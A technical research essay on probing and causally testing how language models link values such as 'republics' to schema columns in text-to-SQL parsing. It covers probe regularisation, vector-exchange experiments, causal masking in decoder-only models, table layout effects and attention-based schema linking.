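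Suppose *n* = 8,000, as in the Llama experiment, and $\sigma_f$ = 1. An irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a typical covariance of 0.00011 and a weight of 0.00011/0.0001 ≈ 1.1. A useful direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the birth year has a covariance of 1 and a weight of 1/4 = 0.25, less than a quarter of the irrelevant direction's weight. With *λ* = 10,000, which worked best for Llama, the irrelevant direction's weight drops to 0.0001, while the useful direction's weight drops only to 0.19.

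Testing on new examples identifies some of these probes but not all. On held-out prompts, the error of Llama's least-squares probe rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while that of the ridge probe barely changed. But in a small transformer, the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error even on held-out sequences, yet it had almost no influence on the output.

The theory covers probes that predict a number, whereas a column probe chooses among columns with a softmax. The same problem seems possible there, so column probes are worth training with several penalties to compare how much their directions change the SQL. Emneby and colleagues chose their penalty this way, because too strong a penalty made the interventions less effective again. Shi and colleagues' low learning rate may even have helped, since stopping training early leaves little time for large weights to develop on directions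 that barely vary.

A single probe can also use both directions that the model uses and directions that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the vectors of Gemma-2-9B into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few learned components. Removing features that both the model and a truth probe used changed up to 27% of the outputs. Removing features that only the probe used changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

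### A binding that models do use

Interventions can also confirm that a model uses what a probe reads. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied how Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B keep track of facts in a text. In one example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, so "Berlin" is (2, 2), for the second person and the second relation. This numbering treats the text as a table with a row for each person and a column for each relation.

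A linear regression on the vectors of the place names recovered both numbers almost perfectly, using only two to five directions in a middle layer. Along the two most important directions, the vectors form a grid with one cell for each pair of numbers.

Dai and colleagues then asked the models questions by example, such as what goes with Jose if Sean goes with Perm. While Llama answered, they moved the vector for "Berlin" across the grid. The score for "Berlin" was highest when its vector was in cell (2, 2) and decreased with distance from the cell's centre. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

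They also shifted a vector from one relation to the next:

$$h'=h+\alpha W^\top s$$

Here *W* projects a vector onto the grid's directions, *s* is the average difference between projected vectors with neighbouring relation numbers, and *α* sets the strength. The edit lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell. This is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy, because the edit moves the model towards a specific answer that can be predicted in advance.

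The texts were synthetic, and Dai and colleagues note that the models may also rely on other cues. The task also differs from column-value matching, because the text states that Jose lives in Berlin, while the question about African republics does not state that a republic is a form of government. A model could store stated facts in a grid and still link "republics" to its column in some other way.

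### The missing experiment for columns

No published study appears to have changed a value's vector along a column probe's directions and then checked the resulting SQL. The experiment would need a parser that writes values as well as columns, such as the T5 parser, and a column probe trained on that parser's fine-tuned encoder.

If "Africa" and "republics" are each one token, exchanging their complete vectors after the encoder's last layer would not change the query the decoder writes. The decoder's attention is a weighted sum over tokens, and in T5 and BART this sum doesn't depend on the order of the encoder's vectors, so the decoder would still receive the same set of vectors.

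The exchange should therefore cover only the part of each vector that the probe uses. Let *P* be the projection onto the directions that $W_v$ extracts. The new vectors are

$$x_1'=x_1+P(x_2-x_1),\qquad x_2'=x_2+P(x_1-x_2)$$

For instance, suppose $W_v$ keeps the first two numbers of a vector and ignores the third, which identifies the word. Then (2, 0, 5) for "Africa" becomes (0, 2, 5), and (0, 2, −5) for "republics" becomes (2, 0, −5). The probe now assigns "Africa" the scores that "republics" had, and vice versa, so the pairing score *D* from the earlier example changes from 2.0 to −2.0. If a value has several tokens, one can add the same shift to each, which moves their average by that amount.

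A parser that chooses columns by these directions should now write GovernmentForm = 'Africa' and Continent = 'Republic'. To measure smaller effects, one can supply the query up to "Continent =" and compare the probabilities of the two values:

$$M=\log p(\text{Africa})-\log p(\text{Republic})$$

*M* is positive when the parser is undisturbed and answers the question correctly. If the parser uses the probe's directions, the exchange should make *M* negative.

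Questions with one value make it possible to test the column in the WHERE clause directly. One takes "How many countries are republics?" and replaces the probe's part of the vector for "republics" with the same part of "Africa" from "How many countries are in Africa?" If the parser uses these directions, GovernmentForm should change to Continent. One can also move the vector without a second question:

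$$x'=x+\alpha\,W_v^\top(c_{\text{Continent}}-c_{\text{GovernmentForm}})$$

This direction most quickly raises the probe's score for Continent relative to its score for GovernmentForm. The shift should stay within the range of differences between real values. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues that unnatural vectors can activate pathways the model never normally uses.

If the question contains one value, the encoder may already have marked GovernmentForm as the column the question needs. The decoder could then keep that column even if it normally uses the value's vector as well, just as the T5 parser still worked after losing one route. The exchange is therefore worth repeating in earlier layers, where the altered value can still influence the columns' vectors. This is less of a problem for questions with two values because both columns are marked.

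Spider has few suitable questions, but templates filled with entries from its databases could supply more. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) provides small models and synthetic questions that would be convenient for a first trial, and one of its five difficulty levels adds conditions to 80% of the queries. However, its questions name the columns, and on the simplest level a two-layer model took the column names from the question instead of the schema. New questions would have to leave the column name out.

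### Controls and possible outcomes

The main control repeats the exchange along *k* random directions. Two values usually differ less along random directions than along the probe's, so one should scale the random change to the same length. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They deleted a direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. Across the first eight layers, this lowered performance on a navigation task by 15.2 points more than on a logic task. When they instead deleted random directions that removed as much of the vectors, the difference averaged −1.9 points.

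Three more checks help to interpret the result:

- Exchange "Africa" with "Europe" instead of "republics". The column should stay the same.
- Copy the complete vector of "Africa" into the question about republics. If the decoder uses the value's vector at all, it should now write Continent = 'Africa'.
- Delete the probe's directions and train a new probe on the remainder. If it still finds the column, the exchange left other copies of the link in place.

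The table lists the possible results.

| Effect of the exchange | Result of the checks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The column or pairing changes as predicted | Random directions change little | The parser's choice of column depends on information in these directions |
| No change | A new probe still finds the column | Undecided, and the exchange should cover more directions |
| No change | A new probe fails, but copying the complete vector changes the column | The parser works out the column from something else in the vector, such as the word's identity |
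| No change | Copying the complete vector has no effect either | The decoder gets the column from elsewhere, so an earlier layer is worth testing |
| The query changes | Random directions change it as much | The intervention causes general damage and says nothing about the link |

About 100 questions could be enough to detect a large effect. If the exchange along the probe's directions reversed the pairing in 30 questions and the random exchange did so in 5 others, McNemar's statistic would be 25²/35 = 17.9, far above the 3.84 needed for significance.

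If the parser's choice changes as predicted, that would show that these directions can alter it. Testing whether the parser works without them requires deleting them repeatedly, as Jiang did.

One could test the claim that better alignment made GAP's parsers better by fine-tuning the same parser from BART's encoder and from GAP's, then running the exchange on both. If the claim is right, the exchange should change more pairings in the GAP parser, especially on questions that only this parser answers correctly. If it changes as many pairings in both parsers, the BART parser has probably learned the same link during fine-tuning, and the 21-point gap between the frozen encoders would not explain why GAP's parser is better.

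## Adapting the probe to decoder-only models

In BART's encoder, the vectors for "republics" and GovernmentForm can each draw on the other. Most current language models are decoder-only, so each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. One can train the same probe on these vectors, but what they can contain depends on whether the question or the schema comes first.

### What each token can draw on

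In a decoder-only model, an attention head computes the same weighted average as in an encoder, except that the sum stops at the current token:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_jW_V$$

The softmax that produces the weights also covers only the tokens up to *i*. This restriction is known as the causal mask.

Suppose the input consists of three columns (Continent, GovernmentForm and LifeExpectancy, in that order) and the question about African republics. The table shows which parts of the input can influence the two vectors the probe compares.

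| Order of the input | Vector for "republics" | Vector for GovernmentForm |
|---|---|---|
| Columns, question | All columns and the question | Continent |
| Question, columns | The question | The question and Continent |
| Columns, question, columns again (read from the second list) | All columns and the question | All columns and the question |
| Question, columns, question again (read from the second question) | All columns and the question | The question and Continent |

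If the schema comes before the question, the column GovernmentForm has the same vector for every question about the database. The vector for "republics" can depend on the whole question only because the word comes last. In "flights arriving in ASY Airport", the vector for "ASY" can depend on "arriving" but not on "Airport".

If the question comes first in a decoder-only model's input, "republics" has the same vector for every database. Renaming the GovernmentForm column to Regime, or deleting it, would not change that vector. Shi and colleagues put the question first, so using their input format with a decoder-only model gives a different test, in which the columns' vectors can reflect the question but the question's vectors can't reflect the columns.

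A probe can still do well with either order, because "republics" and "government form" have related meanings even when neither vector contains information from the other. Running the question and the columns through the model separately measures how much of the accuracy comes from this similarity. Any accuracy above that level comes from processing them together.

Putting the schema first helps because the column vectors then can't depend on the question. They can't mark the columns the question uses, which Column Prediction may have trained GAP's encoder to do. A probe that ignored the value would rank the columns in the same order for every question about a database. The value's vector can still include information about a column name from earlier in the question, so the tests for that shortcut are still needed.

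### Repeating the columns or the question

Repeating the input gets around the causal mask, because tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) demonstrates this with Mistral-7B, using sentences that begin with the same words but end differently. The shared words have identical vectors in the first copy but different vectors in the second, and the difference can come only from the endings.

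Repeating the input doesn't guarantee that a frozen model makes good use of the second copy. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) argues that models need fine-tuning to use the extra context fully. *TILE* (Lefebvre, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) turned table rows into text and passed a frozen language model's vectors to a separate predictor. Reading from a second copy of the row lowered the normalised score by 0.9 to 1.2 points out of 100 on classification tasks and raised it by at most 0.25 on regression tasks. Low probe accuracy on repeated input is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't link the value to its column.

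Repetition also makes a mark possible again, because the columns the probe reads now come after a question. It makes sense to run the schema-first version as well and to use the pairing test, which cancels the mark's effect.

Another option is to read from a later token that can attend to the whole prompt, such as its last token. The single vector at that token then has to represent every value in the question. Reading even later, after the model has written the query up to WHERE, makes the task too easy. The vector there determines the next token, so the probe would mostly detect the column name the model is about to write.

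### Extractive Schema Linking as a worked design

Glass and colleagues built a schema linker for decoder-only models that repeats the columns. Adapted to the republics question, its input looks like this:

```
CREATE TABLE country (
  Continent TEXT,
  GovernmentForm TEXT,
  LifeExpectancy NUMBER );
To answer: Give the average life expectancy for
countries in Africa which are republics.
We need columns:
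« country Continent »
« country GovernmentForm »
« country LifeExpectancy »
```

For each candidate, the linker joins the final vectors of the opening and closing brackets and applies a linear layer:

$$p_j=\sigma\big(w\cdot[e_j^{\text{open}};\,e_j^{\text{close}}]\big)$$

Here σ converts the score into the probability that the query needs column *j*. The opening bracket comes before the column name, so only the closing bracket's vector can contain information from the name between the brackets. Both vectors can contain information from the full schema and the question.

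Glass and colleagues trained the linear layer together with DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. The resulting linker's area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking, was 98.5 on Spider's development questions and 93.8 on BIRD's. When they instead fine-tuned the same model to write out a list of columns, it scored 78.7 and 69.2 and took over twenty times as long. Accuracy in writing SQL for Spider's development questions was 78.7% with the full schema, 82.4% with the linker's choice of columns and their predicted roles, and 84.0% with exactly the right columns.

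Freezing the language model and training only *w* would turn this into a probe, but it would still not test column-value matching, because the linear layer scores each column without using the value's vector. The probe could correctly select both Continent and GovernmentForm without indicating which one "republics" belongs to.

There are two ways to add the value. The first uses the bilinear score to compare the value's vector in the question with the closing bracket's vector. The second replaces "We need columns:" with "The column that contains 'republics' is one of:", runs the model once per value, and applies a softmax to the candidates' scores. In this version, the same question has different correct answers for "Africa" and "republics", so a mark for the whole question is not enough.

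The bilinear version seems the better main test because the other version names the value, which prompts the model to match it to a column. The model may do this when prompted without making the same match when it writes SQL. In both versions, the representations of later candidates can contain information about earlier ones, so the candidates' order should vary between examples.

### Which layer and which tokens

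The last layer of a decoder-only model is a poor place to look for information the model uses, because other tokens never attend to its output. The last-layer vector for "republics" serves only to predict the next word, which the prompt already supplies, so whatever the vector contains about GovernmentForm cannot affect the SQL. In an encoder-decoder model such as BART, the decoder does attend to the encoder's last layer.

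Lefebvre and colleagues found that the last layer was also worse for prediction. They compared every layer of seven language models on 27 datasets, using a simple linear predictor. Vector quality rose steeply in the early layers, levelled off around the middle and declined towards the output. The best layer was always in the middle third of the model, such as layer 14 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the full system, using the last layer of that model instead lowered scores by about 0.6 to 0.9 points on classification and 2.3 to 2.9 on regression.

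Their task was to predict a property of a row, such as a film's rating, so the best layer for matching values to columns may be different. One pass through the model provides the vectors of all layers, so testing every layer again takes little extra compute. The layer should again be chosen on held-out databases. If 32 layers all had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best result on 500 test questions would on average be about 4.6 points too high. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller.

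In a decoder-only model, unlike an encoder, the vector for the first token of a column name contains no information from the tokens after it. In GovernmentForm, for example, the vector for "Government" contains nothing from "Form". Pooling by averaging the name's token vectors or taking the last one avoids this.

If the input includes table entries, long cells can dominate an average. Suppose a row has two columns with 5 tokens each and a description with 90. The description then makes up 90% of the row's average vector. Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by giving each text column its own vector:

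$$c_j=\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i\in I_j}h_i$$

where $I_j$ is the set of token positions for column *j* and $h_i$ is the vector of token *i*. In their linear test, this worked better than averaging the whole row or taking its last token at every layer. A column probe that uses several sample entries should average the tokens within each entry first and then average the entries, so that each counts equally.

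Their set $I_j$ doesn't suit a column-value probe. They write each cell as "The GovernmentForm is Republic", and $I_j$ covers the header as well as the value, so a value vector built from it would contain the column name that the probe has to predict. The probe should average only the tokens of the value.

The best pooling method for decoding may be a bad choice for interventions. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 methods on three decoder-only models and 17 concepts. The methods that best detected a concept produced directions that had almost no effect when used to steer the model's text.

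### Position or meaning when the prompt contains the table

Many prompts include table rows as well as column names. If a row lists "Republic" under GovernmentForm, the model can match "republics" to that entry and use the table's layout to find the header. A parser can reasonably do this, and for ambiguous values such as "Georgia" the layout is the better guide. But when the prompt includes such rows, an accurate probe no longer shows that the model associates republics with forms of government.

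Language models depend on layout. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, asked three small models to find the row with a given value and return the entry from another named column. Each table had 256 cells filled with random strings, so the models could not rely on meaning. They wrote every table both row by row, with the headers listed once at the top, and column by column, with each header next to its own values.

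With 64 rows and 4 columns, the models did better row by row, by 42 to 54 percentage points. With 4 rows and 64 columns, they did better column by column, by 35 to 59 points. The errors of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, show why:

| Table and format | Right row | Right column | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rows, 64 columns, written row by row | 69.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 64 rows, 4 columns, written column by column | 7.0% | 77.0% | 6.7% |

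In a wide table written row by row, the model must match each entry to one of 64 headers by its position in the row, and it mostly fails. When the header is next to the values, the model usually finds the right column. A probe's accuracy could vary with the format for the same reason.

Column order also changes the cells' vectors. Tchuitcheu, Lu and Dooms (2026), in *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning*, shuffled the rows and columns of 20 tables and compared the cells' vectors before and after, on a scale where 1 means their geometry is unchanged. For GPT-3.5's embeddings, the average similarity was 0.77 after shuffling all rows and 0.42 after shuffling all columns. For Llama 3, it was 0.32 and 0.19. The vectors therefore depend on layout, but these figures don't show whether the link between a cell and its header remained after shuffling.

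To separate the effects of layout and meaning, one can train the probe on normal tables, where both indicate the same column, and test it on tables where they don't. The next table shows the expected results for "republics" if the original table lists "Republic" under GovernmentForm.

| Change in the test prompt | Prediction from layout | Prediction from meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the headers Continent and GovernmentForm but leave the entries in place | Continent | GovernmentForm |
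| Replace the value with the same made-up word in the question and the table | GovernmentForm | Close to guessing |
| Remove the rows and keep the column names | Close to guessing | GovernmentForm |

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same principle to study how models retrieve facts from a prompt. Its prompts describe objects in boxes and ask which box contains a certain object. The researchers copy internal vectors from one prompt into another, choosing the pair so that each possible retrieval mechanism would produce a different answer. If the model retrieves by position, it should name the box whose position matches that of the answer in the other prompt. The grid of numbered people and relations that Dai and colleagues found is one way a model could store such positions.

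The header exchange may not separate the effect of a header's meaning from that of its position. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) reports that models that embed whole tables give extra weight to content near the beginning, so experiments that rename headers measure both effects. Headers listed once at the top may have an advantage simply because of their position. Repeating the test with the table written column by column, as Ma and colleagues did, would show whether the result depends on where the headers appear.

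### What attention to a table shows

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, studied 16 language models on 2,000 questions and statements about tables. As the models generated their answers, attention was spread across the table in the early layers, narrowed to a few relevant cells in the middle layers and spread out again in the later layers. For "which nation won the most gold medals?", attention narrowed to the cell "China" and the header "Gold". In Llama-3.1-8B, attention was narrow in layers 10 to 15, which include the layer with the best vectors in TILE.

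Wang and colleagues tested whether five models need this attention by setting all attention to the table to zero in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking it in either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points, which is most of the models' normal accuracy. The effect of blocking it in the last quarter depended on the model family. TAMA, a version of Llama trained on tables, lost 58.8 and 56.3 points in the first two quarters but only 6.5 in the last, whereas the Qwen models had large losses in all four.

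This is good evidence that the models use the table, but little evidence that they match values to columns, because the intervention blocks headers and cells together. A model that can't access the table can't access the answer either, so its accuracy would collapse even if it had never linked a value to a column.

Attention to individual cells is a weaker guide. On 200 lookup questions, Wang and colleagues took the 20 cells with the most attention in the middle layers. These cells corresponded to the model's answer on 53.0% of questions for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Even when the correct cell was among those with the most attention, the models answered only 65.6% and 71.2% of the questions correctly.

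A test of matching would need to be narrower. With the schema first, one could block only the attention from "republics" to GovernmentForm, and compare the resulting SQL with the SQL the model writes when only the attention from "republics" to an irrelevant column is blocked. Later tokens can still attend to GovernmentForm directly, so it is worth also testing with both routes blocked, as with the T5 parser.

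### Reading schema links from attention

*AttnLink* gives the model the question, the schema and then a list of candidate columns, such as "GovernmentForm@country", with an instruction to copy one of them. It ranks the candidates by the average attention that each one's tokens receive from the last token of the prompt in one attention head.

The untrained version leaves the model's weights unchanged but needs labels to choose the attention head. The researchers picked the head that did best on 400 training questions from BIRD and used it for all datasets. The trained version fine-tunes the model so that this kind of attention falls on the columns in the gold SQL.

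The metric is mean average precision, which is higher when the needed columns rank closer to the top. If a question needs two columns and they rank first and third, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. The table shows the average over questions, in percent, for Qwen3.5-9B, with a separate ranking model for comparison. Spider2-SQLite is a set of 135 questions about more complex databases.

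| Method | Spider | BIRD | Spider2-SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 89.68 | 71.75 | 63.11 |
| AttnLink, untrained | 92.27 | 79.84 | 67.80 |
| AttnLink, untrained, without the copy instruction | 34.72 | 25.61 | 21.65 |
| AttnLink, trained | 99.22 | 95.95 | 83.29 |

The untrained version beats a model built for ranking, so the pretrained model evidently contains useful information about which columns a question needs. The result is unlikely to come from the candidates' positions in the list. When the researchers shuffled the list in eight ways on BIRD, the score stayed between 79.7 and 80.4, and the same head always came first among the 16 in its layer.

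The signal depends heavily on the prompt, however. When the researchers asked the model to explain which columns were relevant instead of copying one, the score fell by 46 to 58 points. They kept the same head, so another head might have done better with the new instruction. Even so, attention measured under a copy instruction is weak evidence about what the model does when it writes SQL. The researchers call the attention an "operational rather than causal signal". Attention in the trained version is even weaker evidence about the original model, because training may have created the pattern.

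To adapt AttnLink to individual values, one can ask the model to copy the column that contains "republics", and then the column that contains "Africa". The logarithms of the four attention weights can serve as the scores in the pairing test. A positive result would indicate that attention changes with the value in the right direction.

### Small models for checking these claims

One can try such experiments on TinySQL, a dataset whose versions each have 100,000 synthetic examples. Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned 20 models for it, based on three language models with 33 million, 500 million and about 1 billion parameters. The smallest model has only two layers, so one can test every attention head separately.

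Some versions replace column names in the question with synonyms, such as "earnings" for the column "salary". These versions are the better choice because a model can't copy the column names from the question. But only the smallest model was trained on queries with WHERE conditions, and that model would need further fine-tuning on questions that give a value without naming its column.

A model of this size probably encodes little about republics or forms of government. It is better suited to testing the mechanism, for example whether a link disappears when the schema and the question swap order, or whether a probe's predictions move with the headers when the headers are swapped. Results about background knowledge would have to come from the larger models.
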